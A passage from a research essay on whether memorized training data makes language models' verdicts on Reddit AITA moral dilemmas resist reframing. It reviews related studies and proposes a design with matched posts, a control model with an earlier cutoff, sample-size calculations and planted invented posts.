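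The study has no comparison group of posts the models had already seen. Its flip rates are a fair estimate of how these four models respond to rewriting when they have no verdict to recall, but the rates might be lower on posts the models remember. The difference might be small. Suppose a model recalled the verdict on a fifth of old posts, in every version, and treated the rest like new ones. Persuasion cues would then flip about 8.6% of verdicts on old posts instead of 10.8%. Comparing this study with one on older posts couldn't reveal a two-point gap, because moving the instructions alone can flip more than a fifth of verdicts.

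### Unrelated stories in front of older posts

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) left the posts unchanged and put an unrelated story in the system prompt. A pleasant story might describe a slow Saturday breakfast, a neutral one brushing out a hairdo after a party, and an unpleasant one a foul-smelling drunk who grabs your sleeve at a station. They used ten stories of each kind and 250 AITA posts. The table gives the average probability that each model assigned to YTA.

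| Model | No story | Pleasant | Neutral | Unpleasant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 16.2% | 10.0% | 17.1% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47.2% | 34.4% | 35.8% | 28.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 48.5% | 23.4% | 22.1% | 12.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.1% | 5.4% | 5.7% | 5.4% |

Shaw and colleagues report that irrelevant stories can shift moral judgments by over 30%, but that figure comes from short scenarios with two possible actions. For AITA posts, they emphasize that unpleasant stories made ESH more likely, by up to 7.1 points. The largest change, however, was in Qwen3's judgments, and it doesn't fit the idea that unpleasant stories make models more disapproving. A neutral story more than halved Qwen3's probability of answering YTA, and an unpleasant one made the model even more lenient. The presence of any story seems to have mattered more than its mood. The prompt also ran oddly from the story straight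 into "Later, you are a tool for evaluating moral dilemmas", and small models may simply have handled that badly.

These posts come from Sachdeva and van Nuenen's 2022–2023 collection. They predate GPT-4.1's cutoff by more than a year, and the other three models came out in 2024 and 2025, so all four may well have seen them. Because the text of each post was intact, a model that had memorized the verdict should have recalled it easily. Yet after the unpleasant stories, Qwen3 can have kept a recalled YTA verdict for at most about 12% of the posts, because otherwise its average would have been higher.

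GPT-4.1 changed the least by far, with no verdict's average moving more than 3 points. Memorization could have contributed, since GPT-4.1 is the largest of the four models and the most likely to have memorized verdicts. But it also gave NTA a probability of about 87% when shown no story, and a model that clears nearly everyone has little room to become more lenient. Averages can also hide changes that cancel out, so this result isn't comparable with the 7.3% of verdicts that GPT-4.1 flipped after surface edits to the newer posts.

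## Whether familiar items resist changes more than new ones

No direct comparison of framing effects on seen and unseen AITA posts appears to exist, and researchers tend to take all their posts from one side of the training cutoff. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) uses 1,000 contested posts from January to March 2025, the same months van Nuenen and Sachdeva chose, for the same reason. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* uses both old and new posts, but from different forums. The 200 old posts are from AITA, and the 400 new ones, from early 2026, are from r/TrueUnpopularOpinion, where people post opinions they expect others to dislike. Any difference between the two sets could therefore be due to either the forum or the age of the posts.

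Few studies directly test whether familiar items resist changes more than new ones, which requires changing both kinds of item and comparing how much the answers change. The closest evidence comes from news questions, psychology experiments and reading tests.

### Stored facts and false passages

Memory protects a model's answers most clearly on questions of fact. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) asked models about news events, such as whom Joe Biden nominated to lead the US health department in December 2020. They paired each question with a short passage, written like a news report, that asserted a plausible false answer. They asked 1,827 questions about events before the models' cutoffs and 1,802 about events after them.

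One of several instructions told the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge, and to give the answer it believed correct if they conflicted. Another told it to check the passage and then treat it as the main basis for the answer. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer.

| Model | Own belief decides, old events | Own belief decides, new events | Passage comes first, old events | Passage comes first, new events |
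|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 92.0% | 74.8% | 91.2% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 80.5% | 87.0% | 94.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 79.9% | 93.4% | 86.8% | 89.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 88.8% | 86.8% | 76.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1% | 94.1% | 91.6% | 94.0% |

When instructed to go by their own beliefs, all five models resisted the false passage more often for old events than for new ones, with a gap of 49 percentage points for GPT-5.1. The same pattern would be expected for verdicts if the claim about memory is correct. But the gap depended heavily on the instruction. When the models were instructed to put the passage first, it shrank for all of them except Llama, for which it reversed.

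The models still had the answers. GPT-5.1 answered 552 of the old questions correctly under the first instruction but gave the false answer to the same questions under the second. When a further instruction warned it that the passage might mislead and told it to put its own knowledge first, it got 546 of them right again. Magar and Schwartz's distinction between storing an answer and using it evidently applies to modern models too.

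A model may not use a stored answer even when it is free to do so. Without a passage, DeepSeek V3 could answer 749 of the old questions correctly, and Llama could answer 959. Although both models had been told to give the answer they believed, DeepSeek still adopted the false answer on about 63% of the questions it knew, and Llama on about 70%. These percentages are calculated from the rates that Lai and Huang report for the other questions.

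These gaps are probably larger than they would be for moral verdicts. Without a passage, the models got at most 10% of the answers about new events right, so following the passage was sensible. A model that reads a new AITA post has the whole story and can judge for itself. But a stored verdict might also survive a change in framing more easily than a stored fact survives a false report, which could make the gap for verdicts larger. A false passage directly contradicts the stored answer, while a kinder version of the bike story never says that the forum was wrong to blame the brother.

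### Textbook experiments with invented content

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested models on two versions of classic psychology experiments, the textbook version and one with the same structure but invented content. Most of the experiments used a single model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B.

One test measured anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift toward a number they have just seen. On an index where 0 means the number had no effect and 1 means the estimate followed it completely, people score about 0.49. The model scored exactly 0 on general-knowledge questions and about 0.95 on questions about invented quantities, such as figures for made-up commodities.

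Bose offers a simpler reading of this result, which otherwise looks like very strong support for the claim. For an invented quantity, the anchor is the only information in the prompt, so repeating it may be rational. The experiment has no questions where the model knows something relevant but not the answer, and a new AITA post is much closer to that case. The result shows that firmly knowing a fact can make a model immune to an irrelevant number, but it is little evidence of how a model treats a quarrel it has never seen.

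Bose's framing experiment is more relevant. In the textbook version, the model responds to a disease outbreak by choosing between a sure outcome and a gamble, both described in terms of either gains or losses. The framing effect is the share of runs in which the model takes the sure option under the gain wording, minus the share under the loss wording.

| What the prompt included | Textbook scenario | Invented scenario |
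|---|---|---|
| No mention of the experiment | 0.020 | 0.019 |
| The experiment's name | 0.619 | 0.787 |
| The name, and a warm, cooperative persona | 0.562 | 0.537 |

When the experiment was named, the wording affected the new scenario more than the familiar one, as the claim predicts. This is weak evidence. Each version was a single scenario, so the difference could come from anything that distinguishes a disease outbreak from the invented logistics failure. Without the name, the wording had almost no effect on either scenario, and adding one sentence about personality removed the difference.

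A deeper problem with using this result is that memory may affect famous framing experiments and AITA posts in opposite ways. A model that remembers a famous framing experiment remembers that the wording sways people. If it imitates a typical subject once it reads the experiment's name, as Bose thinks possible, its memory produces the framing effect. Memorizing an AITA verdict should instead reduce the effect, because the model has memorized an answer.

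The difference between familiar and new items can be large, as the conformity experiment shows. In psychologist Solomon Asch's original, people judged which of three lines matched another after hearing a group unanimously give a plainly wrong answer, and about a third of them went along with the group. When Bose named the experiment and gave Llama 3.3 70B the agreeable persona, the model followed the group in 46.2% of trials with the textbook lines but only 3.8% with invented strings of symbols. A researcher who used only the textbook version would have thought the model far easier to sway than it was on new material.

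So familiarity can raise or lower a measured effect, depending on what the model stored. A stored AITA verdict is more like the known fact in the anchoring test than like the script of a famous experiment, which favours the claim that familiar items resist changes more than new ones. But a model that stored only the label NTA would look easier to sway on a familiar post, as the earlier discussion of perspective flips showed.

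### Moral ratings that stay put when the meaning changes

If a model is repeating stored judgments, it should sometimes repeat one after a scenario has changed and the judgment no longer fits. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, took 30 one-sentence moral scenarios from published studies and changed a few words in each, sometimes a single letter, so that it looked similar but meant something else. They had 374 people rate either the originals or the altered versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and asked four models to rate both. The table gives the average ratings for some of the scenarios, with the original first.

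| What changed | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him / to shave him | −2.94 / 0.48 | −3.90 / −3.82 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully / rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 / −1.35 | 3.86 / 3.81 |
| Leaving children alone in a car for two hours / two seconds | −3.35 / −1.87 | −3.90 / −3.65 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats / rats | −2.78 / 1.24 | −3.96 / −1.59 |

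Across all 30 scenarios, people's ratings moved by an average of 2.20 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the original and altered versions correlated at 0.99, compared with 0.54 for people. Llama 3.1 70B's ratings moved by 1.18 points, about half as much as people's. The models probably weren't just correcting apparent typos, since the instructions warned that surprising words were not mistakes.

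Of these studies, this one is the closest to moral verdicts, and its results could partly reflect recall. Schröder and colleagues suspect that the wording of the original scenarios is common in training data, but they attribute the results to models responding to how similar two texts look, which would happen with new sentences too. If a model associates "cut the beard off of a local elder" with cruelty, it will rate the act badly whether or not the sentence was in its training data. The study has no new scenarios that could separate this effect from memory. However, GPT-4o-mini's rating for the traps rose by more than two points when the cats were changed to rats, so the model wasn't simply repeating a stored number.

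The scenarios are also far shorter than AITA posts, and the changes altered the facts rather than how the story was told. The results are still a reason to be cautious about light edits. If a model barely reacts when "shame" becomes "shave", then keeping its verdict after someone adds a sentence about the weather is poor evidence of careful judgment, whether the post is old or new.

### Memory of the item or knowledge of the genre

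The best evidence against the claim comes from *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026), which studied benchmarks that ask a model whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Models can do surprisingly well on MNLI, an old and widely copied benchmark, even with every noun deleted or the words shuffled. They do much worse on ANLI, a harder benchmark, when it is altered in the same way. One possible reason is that the models memorized MNLI and recognize its items despite the changes.

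To test this, the researchers searched a public training corpus for the first sentence of each item. They then damaged the items in five ways and compared how much accuracy four open models lost on items whose first sentence appeared in the corpus with how much they lost on the rest. Across MNLI and the three rounds of ANLI, this made 80 comparisons. Only seven showed a clear difference, in both directions, and about four would be expected to by chance. The average difference was −0.8 points. Items the models had probably seen lost about as much accuracy as the others, whereas the claim about memory predicts that they would lose less and the perturbation sensitivity hypothesis predicts that accuracy on them would collapse.

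This null result is weaker evidence than it looks. An item counted as "found" if its first sentence appeared anywhere in the corpus, which often happened because the benchmark's writers had taken that sentence from Wikipedia. Second sentences that were long enough to search for appeared in only 1 to 4% of cases. So the models had mostly seen an item's source, not the item itself or its answer. This is like comparing AITA stories a model has read with ones it hasn't, with no reason to think it ever read the verdicts. The corpus was also an earlier version of the training data for two of the models, and the developers of the other two haven't published theirs.

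The second experiment avoids these problems by using 368 new items, which Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built from Wikipedia text written after September 1, 2026, so none of their models could have seen them. They had 168 of the items written in MNLI's style and 148 written to avoid the clues that give away MNLI's answers. MNLI's writers often produced a contradiction by adding a word such as "not" or "never", so a simple program that reads only the second sentence gets 54% of the answers right, compared with about a third for guessing.

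The table shows how much of its above-chance performance each model kept once the nouns were gone.

| Model | Old MNLI items | New items in MNLI's style | New items without the giveaways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 70% | 75% | 57% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 68% | 73% | 54% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63% | 72% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 60% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 53% | 49% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47% | 54% | 45% |
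| Grok 4.7 | 43% | 50% | 42% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36% | 52% | 37% |

If the models' answers stayed steady on MNLI because they remembered particular items, that steadiness should have disappeared on new items. Instead, all eight models held up slightly better on new items in the same style than on the old ones. The new items are easier, which may explain the improvement, but it's hard to see evidence of memorization in these results. The advantage reversed when the researchers removed the small words that give away answers and kept only nouns and verbs. The seven models they tested this way kept 42 to 59% of their performance on the new items and 62 to 74% on the old ones.

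The same could be true of AITA. A model that has learned the forum's general attitudes can apply them to a retelling as easily as to the original. A retelling of the bike story still includes the sale, so the model gives the same verdict, and it would do the same for a new story about a bike sold last week. Under this genre explanation, the verdict stays steady because the model is familiar with the kind of story, and memory of the particular story adds nothing.

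If models rely on memory of specific posts, their verdicts should be more stable on posts they saw in training than on unseen posts of the same kind. If they rely on familiarity with the genre, having seen a post should make no difference, but verdicts should become less stable when a retelling removes the features that mark the story as an AITA post, or when the forum seldom discusses that kind of conflict.

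Some earlier results fit the genre explanation well. GPT-4o-mini recognized the genre in most of the rewritten posts in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, and NTA verdicts rarely flipped in the study by van Nuenen and Sachdeva, although the posts in both studies were new to the models. Verdicts also flipped more often once the forum's language was removed from the posts, though the instructions changed too. But none of these results rules out that memory also influences verdicts on old posts.

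A model's answers could also be steady because it has learned something about the subject. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the evidence passages from 1,519 yes/no biomedical questions whose wording has no obvious giveaways. The models they tested kept 64 to 89% of their above-chance performance, most likely because they had learned some medicine. Similarly, a model might give the same verdict whoever tells the story because it has learned that selling other people's property is wrong.

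The reading tests can't show that AITA verdicts work this way, because deleting nouns is very different from retelling a quarrel, and whether one sentence follows from another is not a moral question. They do show that scores on an old, famous benchmark can hold up surprisingly well when its items are changed, for reasons other than memorization.

If the genre explanation is right, testing models on new AITA posts won't solve every measurement problem. The models lost 4 to 25 points of retained performance when new items lacked the cues that give away answers in MNLI. A person who tells a chatbot about a quarrel may not write like someone posting on a forum, and may never ask who was in the wrong. A model could therefore give consistent verdicts on new AITA posts and still adopt the teller's framing in private conversations, even without memorized verdicts.

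### When old and new items get the same score

Another way to test for memorization is to compare a model's accuracy on items from before and after its training cutoff. This shows whether familiarity raises scores but not whether it makes answers harder to change, because the comparison doesn't involve rewriting the items.

*LongSocialBench* (Liu, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models with multiple-choice questions about long online discussions. The models averaged 43.6% on Stack Exchange pages from 2008 to 2018 and 44.9% on Hacker News threads from early 2026, so they did no better on the old pages. But the two sites host very different discussions, which could hide a small advantage for old pages or create a false one. More importantly, contributors wrote the questions for the benchmark, so a model that had memorized an old page would still have no stored answer to recall.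 The comparison is therefore almost irrelevant to whether models remember verdicts, and the researchers say it can't rule out contamination.

In a similar check on weekly verbal puzzles, *ReasoningWeekly* (2025) found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between puzzles from before and after December 2024 (*p* = 0.129).

*Large Language Models as Narrative-Driven Recommenders* (Eberhard, Ruprechter and Helic, 2024) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo requests for film suggestions from a Reddit forum and scored its answers from 0 to 1 on how well they matched the suggestions of the forum's users. The model scored 0.196 on requests from 2016 and 2017, and 0.167 on requests from after the model's training cutoff in September 2021.

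The researchers report no significant decline on newer film requests, but the two 95% confidence intervals barely overlap (0.181 to 0.211 and 0.151 to 0.181). If the intervals are roughly symmetrical and the samples independent, the gap is about 2.7 standard errors, which most researchers would call significant. Even so, the gap isn't evidence of memorized threads, because some newer requests call for films that came out after the cutoff and the researchers collected the newer data differently. Suggesting films is also a different task from judging a conflict. The result is best read as leaving open whether memory makes a difference on Reddit data.

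Similar overall scores can also hide large changes. In *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, Lu and Setiawan (2026) asked Qwen3-14B whether each of 2,554 real claims, many about events in 2020, was true. They then replaced names, such as those of people and places, with placeholders and asked again.

| | Names shown | Names masked |
|---|---|---|
| True claims judged true | 42.1% | 13.1% |
| False claims judged false | 84.6% | 93.7% |
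| All claims judged correctly | 71.0% | 67.8% |

With names masked, the model got wrong most of the true claims it had previously got right, but it correctly rejected more of the false ones. Overall accuracy therefore fell by only 3 points, which understates how much the names mattered. By these figures, at least 15% of the model's verdicts changed. For example, it was completely confident that Kanye West was running for president in 2020, but completely confident that the masked version of the claim was false.

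Some of this drop would happen even without memory of the outcomes, because a claim is harder to check without its names. To estimate how much, Lu and Setiawan repeated the test with GPT-2-XL, which OpenAI trained on text collected by the end of 2017, before nearly all of the events. Masking raised the share of true claims that GPT-2-XL judged true from 39.4% to 68.6%. They conclude that Qwen's drop came mostly from losing the cues to outcomes it had memorized.

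The conclusion is plausible, but GPT-2-XL is a poor control. It got only 60.6% of the original claims right, when calling every claim false would have got 67.9%, so its results are weak evidence of how a capable model without the memories would behave. The masking could also turn a claim into nonsense. The software mistook COVID-19 for a person's name, so a claim that Russia had developed a vaccine against it became a claim that an unnamed place had developed a vaccine to fight an unnamed person. Lu and Setiawan have better evidence from Qwen, whose confidence fell about three times as much for true claims as for false ones when the claims were masked. A general drift toward "false" wouldn't produce that difference, but Qwen's confidence in the false claims was probably lower to begin with and so had less room to fall.

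AITA posts rarely contain names, so the details of the story would have to act as the cue, and a retelling that changed them could prevent a model from recalling its stored verdicts in the same way. Overall agreement with the forum might hardly change, because a model that defaults to NTA without the cue will still match the forum on most posts. The errors would appear in the YTA posts, as they did here in the true claims.

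## A comparison that would isolate the effect of memory

A simple test would retell AITA posts from before and after a model's training cutoff and check whether the model's verdicts flip less often on the old ones. If they did, memory would be only one possible explanation, because old posts also differ from new ones in their topics, in how the forum judged them, and perhaps in who wrote them.

*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) includes a before-and-after comparison of this kind. GPT-4.1 scored 0.744 on periods it might have trained on and 0.728 on later ones, with a 95% interval for the difference of −0.053 to 0.085. The interval accounts only for sampling error, and the two sets of periods also differed in how many papers they covered and possibly in difficulty, so the researchers warn that it puts no limit on the effect of contamination.

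### How old and new posts differ

Language changes quickly enough that differences between older and newer texts can be mistaken for a model's memory of the older ones. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) tried to separate older research papers from newer ones using only word counts, without a language model. This classifier scored 0.753, where guessing would score 0.5, slightly better than the best published test of the model's memory (0.745). *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests that new topics, dates and terminology distinguish the newer papers.

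Reddit also changes over time. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compared 26 communities where people seek information with 90 hobby communities over the same months. Their largest estimate, an 18% fall in posts to one kind of community, matched a trend that had begun before ChatGPT existed. Although they counted posts rather than verdicts, a before-and-after test of framing could similarly mistake an existing trend for an effect of memory.

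Even a small change in the mix of verdicts could affect the flip rate. In the study by van Nuenen and Sachdeva, NAH verdicts flipped about six times as often as NTA verdicts. At those rates, if one set of posts had ten more NAH verdicts and ten fewer NTA verdicts per hundred than another, its flip rate would be 4.5 percentage points higher even if memory had no effect.

Some recent posts are also AI-written. In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) ran a detector over long Reddit texts from 2022 to 2024, including some from r/AITAH, a similar forum. Using a strict threshold, they found little machine-generated text overall, but up to 9% in some communities in some months. A slightly looser threshold doubled the estimate.

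The share may have grown since. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long form AI slop* reports that Pangram, which makes an AI-text detector, classified 13% of Reddit posts over 250 words and 3% of shorter ones as fully AI-generated in April to June 2026. Pangram collected the posts through its browser extension, so they may not be typical of Reddit. *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* (Gilbert, 2026) puts the rate for Reddit at around 5%. Nobody appears to have published a careful estimate for AITA, where many posts are over 250 words.

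AI-written posts among the new posts could hide an effect of memory. When a language model retells a post that already reads like its own prose, it may change less of the wording, so the verdict may flip less often. Verdicts on new posts would then look steadier for a reason unrelated to whether the judging model had seen the posts.

A model is more likely to remember widely copied posts, but people don't choose which posts to copy at random. *A history of the advice genre on Reddit* (Reagle, 2025) describes podcasts, video channels and TikTok accounts that retell Reddit stories, including one TikTok channel with 3.5 million followers. If the people who retell these stories prefer ones with an obvious villain, reframing will change the verdicts less, even in a model that has never seen the stories. They may also prefer stories that divide the audience, since some Reddit forums exist to collect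 the most controversial posts from other forums. The selection could therefore bias the comparison in either direction.

Discarding the famous posts wouldn't solve this. In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated tests in which the questions a model had memorized were also the hardest. Removing those questions left an easier test, so the model's score was still too high.

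### Matching the posts

A researcher should match seen and unseen posts on crowd verdict, clarity of the vote, length and topic. Nguyen and colleagues have already sorted AITA posts into 47 topics. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) notes that how people tell these stories and how readers judge them both vary by topic.

A researcher could measure a post's clarity as the share of its verdict-giving comments that agree with the winning label. Sachdeva and van Nuenen's collection has about 44 such comments per post, enough for a rough measure. Older threads have had longer to gather comments, so the researcher should count only those from a fixed period, such as the 18 hours before the bot tags the post.

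Existing test sets differ widely in how clear-cut their dilemmas are. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* kept the 1,000 posts with the most disagreement out of 3,272. For the perspective flips in *ELEPHANT*, Cheng and colleagues kept only posts where GPT-4o judged the other party to be clearly in the wrong. We would expect verdicts to flip more often in the disputed set, whichever posts the models had seen in training.

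After matching, the researcher can train a word-counting classifier to separate the seen posts from the unseen ones. If it does better than chance, the groups still differ. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) matched texts on quality, date and wording until such a classifier averaged 0.50, the chance level. The best of 18 tests for whether a model had trained on a text then scored only 0.68. When the texts were deliberately mismatched, some scores moved by up to 0.42.

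AITA posts will be harder to match this well, because the seen and unseen ones must come from different dates. Trimming obvious clues may not be enough. In *SoK* (2024), a word-counting classifier could still separate seen books from unseen ones with a score of 0.89 after the first and last tenth of each book were removed. The design therefore needs a way to subtract whatever differences remain.

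### Five versions of each conflict

Each model judges the original post and four rewrites.

| Version | What changes | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | How much verdicts vary between runs |
| Neutral paraphrase | The wording | The effect of new wording, including any loss of recall |
| Sympathetic rewording | The wording and how the narrator comes across | Compared with the paraphrase, the effect of a kinder presentation |
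| Third-person retelling | The wording and the word "I" | Compared with the paraphrase, the effect of a first-person narrator |
| Perspective flip | The wording and whose side the reader hears | Compared with the paraphrase, the effect of who tells the story |

The question and the answer options must be the same every time, or the test will mix the effect of framing with the effect of changed instructions, as happened with the point-of-view rewrites by van Nuenen and Sachdeva. The researcher should record which party the model blames, so that a steady opinion doesn't look like a change when the perspective flips. A model that isn't being tested should write the new versions, and people should check that the events are the same.

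To measure noise, the researcher can run each version ten times and split the runs into two sets of five. A flip occurs when the majority verdict in one set for the paraphrase differs from the majority verdict in one set for the reframed version. The noise floor is how often the majority verdicts differ between two sets for the same version. The flip rate and the noise floor then both compare majority verdicts from sets of five runs.

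A neutral paraphrase separates the effect of framing from the effect of lost recall. In the earlier bike example, when the model recalled a YTA verdict only in the original wording, blame fell from 0.8 in the original to 0.4 in the sympathetic version, twice the true effect of framing. A neutral paraphrase would also prevent recall but present the brother no more sympathetically than the original, so blame would be 0.6. The drop from 0.8 to 0.6 is due to lost recall, and the further drop to 0.4 is due to framing.

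If rewording alone stops the model from recalling a verdict, its verdicts should change more between original and paraphrase on posts it saw in training than on posts it didn't. If they don't, the model may have recalled the verdict for both versions or for neither.

Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, measured contamination by the gap between models' scores on original and paraphrased exam questions. Their method had two problems that would also arise here. On one benchmark, paraphrasing lowered even uncontaminated models' accuracy by about 21 points because the new wording was harder. A paraphrased AITA post could likewise be less clear than the original, so the unseen posts need paraphrases too. The method also missed models that had trained on the paraphrases, though testing with newly written questions caught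 them. Similarly, a model that has learned a bike story from podcast transcripts may recognize it in any wording.

The researcher therefore needs to test recall separately for each post and each rewrite. They can reuse the earlier test with story openings, asking in a new conversation which label the forum chose and which person it blamed. Asking both helps show whether the model memorized the label or the person blamed. The earlier formula then gives the share of verdicts recalled in each version.

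The researcher shouldn't use this test to classify individual posts as remembered or forgotten. Comparing averages over matched groups of posts is safer. A correct answer may mean only that the verdict was easy to guess, and reframing is less likely to change a model's judgment of a post with an obvious verdict, even if the model doesn't remember it.

### A control model with an earlier cutoff

The two sets of posts will still differ in ways that matching misses. A second model with an earlier cutoff helps measure those differences. In this comparison, "middle posts" are dated between the two cutoffs, and "late posts" are dated after both. The newer model has probably seen the middle posts, but the older model hasn't, and neither has seen the late posts.

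If *N* is the newer model's framing effect and *O* the older model's, the estimate is

(*N* on middle posts − *N* on late posts) − (*O* on middle posts − *O* on late posts)

A negative result means memory made the newer model's verdicts look steadier. In this invented example, the framing effect is the flip rate minus the noise floor.

| Model and posts | Flip rate | Noise floor | Framing effect |
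|---|---|---|---|
| Newer model, middle posts | 18% | 3% | 15% |
| Newer model, late posts | 30% | 5% | 25% |
| Older model, middle posts | 30% | 6% | 24% |
| Older model, late posts | 35% | 7% | 28% |

The newer model's framing effect is 10 points smaller on the middle posts. The older model's effect is also smaller on those posts, by 4 points, even though it has seen neither set, so the middle posts are evidently harder to reframe. Subtracting the older model's difference gives −10 − (−4) = −6, an estimate that memory accounts for 6 of the 10 points. Without the older model, a researcher might attribute all 10 to memory. The older model is easier to sway in general, but this doesn't affect the estimate because a difference that applies equally to both sets cancels out.

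The calculation assumes that, without memory, the gap between middle and late posts would be the same for both models. Economists call this assumption "parallel trends". Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) relied on it in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* to estimate how much a model memorizes. They compared the model's results on texts before and after it trained on them with its results on texts it never trained on. They also had to assume that training on a text has no effect before it happens. Here, that means the older model must not have seen the middle posts.

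The assumption of equal drift could fail if the newer model has picked up the forum's general attitudes from the middle months. It might then judge middle posts more steadily without remembering any of them, which would inflate the estimated effect of memory. One partial check is to split the late posts by date and treat the earlier half as if they were the middle posts. Neither model has seen either half, so the estimate should be close to zero. Another partial check is whether the effect is larger for widely copied posts, as it should be if it comes from memory of particular posts.

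Anthropic's published cutoffs would allow a comparison of Claude Opus 4.8 (January 2026) with Claude Opus 5.5 (June 2026), using posts from February to May as the middle set. These models are probably similar enough for a fair comparison. But Reddit severely restricted access to its data in 2023, according to Reagle, and the public dataset by OsamaBsher and Sabri ends in April of that year, so Opus 5.5 may have trained on few or no AITA posts from 2026. Posts from before the restrictions probably have more copies in training data, but the control would then have to be a much older and weaker model, which was the problem with the control in Lu and Setiawan's fact-checking study. It makes sense to try the recent pair first and go back to older posts if the recall test finds nothing.

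### How many posts

Suppose reframing flips 25% of verdicts on unseen posts and 15% on seen ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

posts, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two flip rates. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. For 15% against 25%, this gives

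7.84 × (0.1275 + 0.1875) / 0.10² = 247

or about 250 posts per group. For 20% against 25%, it gives

7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.05² = 1,090

or about 1,100. Halving the difference takes more than four times as many posts.

These numbers are for one model. Subtracting an older model's results adds chance variation. If the older model flips 25% of verdicts in both sets, and its flips are unrelated to the newer model's, the numbers rise to about 540 and 2,270. But the two models will probably tend to flip on the same posts, which would reduce the number needed. Analysing each crowd verdict separately would increase the number again.

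The size of the difference depends on how many verdicts the model recalls. A verdict can't flip if the model recalls it for both versions of a post, so recalling the verdicts on 40% of seen posts would lower the flip rate from 25% to 15%. Recalling 20% would lower it to 20%, and recalling 10% would lower it only to 22.5%. In that last case, even the one-model comparison needs about 4,500 posts per group. A study of ordinary posts could easily miss an effect this small. Including many widely copied posts would help, as long as the researcher matches them on clarity.

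### Planting verdicts in an open model

A researcher could run a stronger experiment, without relying on dates, by inventing quarrels, assigning each a verdict at random, and adding them to the training data of an open model. Choosing the number of copies of each quarrel at random, as Wei and colleagues did in *HUBBLE*, would keep the repeated quarrels comparable with the rest.

For example, the researcher could write 1,500 posts and divide them into five groups of 300, with 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 copies of each post inserted into the training data. Each copy would include a comment giving the verdict. The comment would use a bare label for half the posts and name the person at fault for the other half, to test whether the format affects what the model stores. At 500 tokens per copy, the insertions would total about 13 million tokens.

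The quarrels should be close enough that either verdict is believable. A coin toss assigns each verdict, so the model can't infer it from the story. If the model favours the assigned verdict more often as the number of training copies rises, it must be recalling that verdict. The researcher would then train the model to act as an assistant, because a chatbot may not use a verdict it has stored, and test all five versions. If the claim about memory is right, the framing effect should shrink as the number of copies grows. But if rewriting a post breaks recall, the effect measured from the original could instead grow for posts whose assigned verdict blames the narrator.

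Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, have shown that this is practical. They trained an open model with 1.5 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens and ran ten experiments at once by changing only 1.8% of those tokens. Accuracy rose by about 1 percentage point on test questions that appeared four times with their answers, and by about 19 points on those that appeared 144 times. With a model this small, the 64-copy group may be the only one with a clear effect.

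Bordt and Pawelczyk also offer software for continuing the training of existing OLMo models, which takes much less compute than training from scratch. But models tend to retain material seen late in training better, so posts added at the end would probably produce more recall than posts scattered throughout training.

The experiment's main weakness is that a small open model may not behave like a commercial chatbot, but developers could measure the effect of memory in their own chatbots by adding a few hundred invented quarrels to the training data. Wei, Li and colleagues propose that developers add test questions in this way, at known, random rates, and found that ten or fewer added examples were enough to calibrate simple detectors of memorization.

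### What the results would mean

The table applies to the two-cutoff comparison. Its middle column gives the newer model's framing effect on middle posts minus its effect on late posts, after subtracting the same difference for the older model.

| Recall test on middle posts | Framing effect | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Recall in the original and the rewrites | Smaller, especially for widely copied posts | Supports the claim |
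| Recall in the original and the rewrites | About the same | Refutes the claim for these posts, because the model doesn't use what it stored |
| Recall in the original only | Different when measured from the original, about the same when measured from the paraphrase | Rewording breaks recall, which distorts the usual test |
| No recall | About the same | Memory isn't a problem for posts like these, though it could be for more famous ones |
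| No recall | Smaller | Equal drift has probably failed, or the recall test is too weak |

For a result of "about the same" to refute the claim, the confidence interval should exclude any effect large enough to matter, such as 5 points. A lack of statistical significance isn't enough. The researcher should also report perspective flips separately by crowd verdict, to detect a model that stored only labels.

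To test for genre familiarity, the researcher can rewrite some of the unseen AITA posts as private messages to a chatbot, without the forum's name or style, and reframe those as well. The instructions would again have to stay the same. If verdicts flip equally often on seen and unseen AITA posts but more often on the private messages, the models are probably relying on their familiarity with the genre.

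### Reading existing benchmarks

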